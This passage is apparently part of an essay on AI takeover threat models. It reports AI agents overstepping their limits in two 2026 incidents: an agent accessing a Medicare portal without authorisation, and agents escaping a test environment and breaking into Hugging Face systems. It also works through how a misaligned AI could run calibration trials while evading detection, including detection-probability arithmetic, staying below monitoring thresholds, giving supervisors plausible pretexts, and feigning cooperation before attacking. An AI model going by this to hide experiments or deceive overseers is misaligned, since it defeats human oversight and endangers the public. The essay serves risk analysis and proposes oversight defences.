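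Molecular technology is harder to judge because the number of trials depends on how one counts them. The commenter who described the pinball table suggests that an AI could build a library of small structures, measure them and use the results to predict the properties of many others. If a laboratory tested hundreds of samples in one batch, a statistician would count hundreds of trials, but an observer might see a single experiment. Predictions would be most reliable for structures similar to those in the library. A complicated machine made of many such parts could still behave in ways that did not show up when the parts were measured separately.

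Institutions meet the fewest conditions. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which experienced weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters perform well, and experienced intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and parole officers do not. Shanteau's explanation is that people develop expertise when they face the same kind of task repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. An AI might learn more than a person from the same feedback, but a government's response to an unprecedented event provides very little of it.

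Trials with individuals would be easier to repeat, but could mislead the AI about how an institution would respond. Suppose that one employee in 200 would report an unusual request from an AI system. If the AI tried the request on 20 employees, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that none of them would report it. If it then sent the request to 1,000 employees, at least one would almost certainly report it, and that report might stop everyone else from complying.

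### Whether people would notice

If each trial has an independent probability $q$ of alerting someone, the chance that at least one of $N$ trials does so is

$$1-(1-q)^N .$$

If each trial has a 1 per cent chance of alerting someone, three trials have about a 3 per cent chance of doing so, and 300 have a 95 per cent chance. Running fewer trials therefore helps an AI to stay hidden, but a single conspicuous trial can be riskier than many quiet ones. For example, 50 trials with a 1 per cent chance of detection each have a combined chance of about 39 per cent, which is lower than the risk from one trial with a 50 per cent chance.

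Making trials gentler does not always help an AI avoid detection either. In the valve example, a disturbance one-tenth as large required a hundred times as many samples. If each sample is a separate chance of discovery, the AI would be better hidden only if each were roughly a hundred times less likely to be noticed. This could happen if a monitoring system ignored disturbances below a fixed size.

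Two incidents in 2026, neither of them a calibration trial, give some idea of how long people can take to discover and disclose unauthorised actions by AI agents. In June, an OpenAI agent that was looking up medical spending for an internal test gained access to files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. In July, a group of OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

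| Event | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 19 June | 11–13 July |
| OpenAI linked it to its agents | By 12 August | 20 July |
| The affected organisation knew | 11 September | By 16 July |
| Public disclosure | 24 September | 16 July |

The Medicare dates up to September come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found the access while reviewing old records of its agents' work and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. Staff saw the message the next day. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*, the company said it had spent the time since August checking the facts. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports the public announcement and says an investigation would examine why government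 systems had missed the breach. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026.

The public learned of the Hugging Face breach within five days of its start, but the Medicare breach took 97 days to become public. OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to find the Medicare access, and the agency that ran the portal did not find it until OpenAI wrote to it. Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and the comparison leaves out any undiscovered incidents. But even a few days would be enough time for many of the calibrations in robotics, some of which used less than a minute of robot motion.

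Discovering the trials late could still be useful. If an AI ran its trials in June but needed until December to build something, finding the trials in August would leave four months to respond. But people would have to realise that the trials were part of a larger plan, which could be difficult if, for example, a log showed that a robot had pushed a box but not why.

### Learning through permitted work

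An AI might not have to hide its trials. *Contra EY* ends with a forecast in which an AI spends decades persuading people to let it manage supply chains and run complicated experiments, supposedly to raise living standards, and then attacks them when it no longer needs them. In this forecast, the long trial and error is visible, but nobody recognises the danger. The author's reasons for expecting decades of work may be sound, but they do not show that people would use those decades to stop the AI.

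Permitted work could also supply the information faster than secret work. A company that used an AI to run a chemical plant would expect it to change setpoints and measure the response. Kuntz and colleagues improved the model of a working reactor with one eight-hour experiment, and the AI could run similar experiments with its employer's approval. It would have good sensors, maintenance records and engineers to explain surprising results, all of which would be harder to get in secret.

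An AI with this kind of access would learn most about normal conditions, because companies want their plants to run normally. Bittencourt and colleagues found that routine records contain little data useful for modelling. These records also cannot show how a plant would behave beyond thresholds it has never crossed. An AI could ask for more extreme trials, but it would have to give its supervisors a plausible reason. It could also apply what it learned at one plant to another of the same design, though differences in age and maintenance might make the calibration wrong.

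The optimists' argument is therefore more convincing for a plan that would push an economy or a government into an unfamiliar state, because the AI couldn't learn from small trials how people would respond to the full plan. It is less convincing for a plan based on ordinary machinery, since the AI might learn nearly everything it needed during normal work. Many plans would involve both, and the part that depended on people could fail even if every machine worked.

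People can use calibration too. Timothy Lee notes in Understanding AI that they will have narrow AI systems to help them build simulators. Supervisors with a simulator of a plant could calculate the Fisher information of each experiment an AI proposed, see which parameters it would reveal and ask why the AI needed them. This would expose an experiment that had little to do with its stated purpose. It would help less with parameters that have many legitimate uses. For example, a robot that packs boxes needs to know how much they weigh and how easily they slide, which it would also need to know to barricade a door with them.
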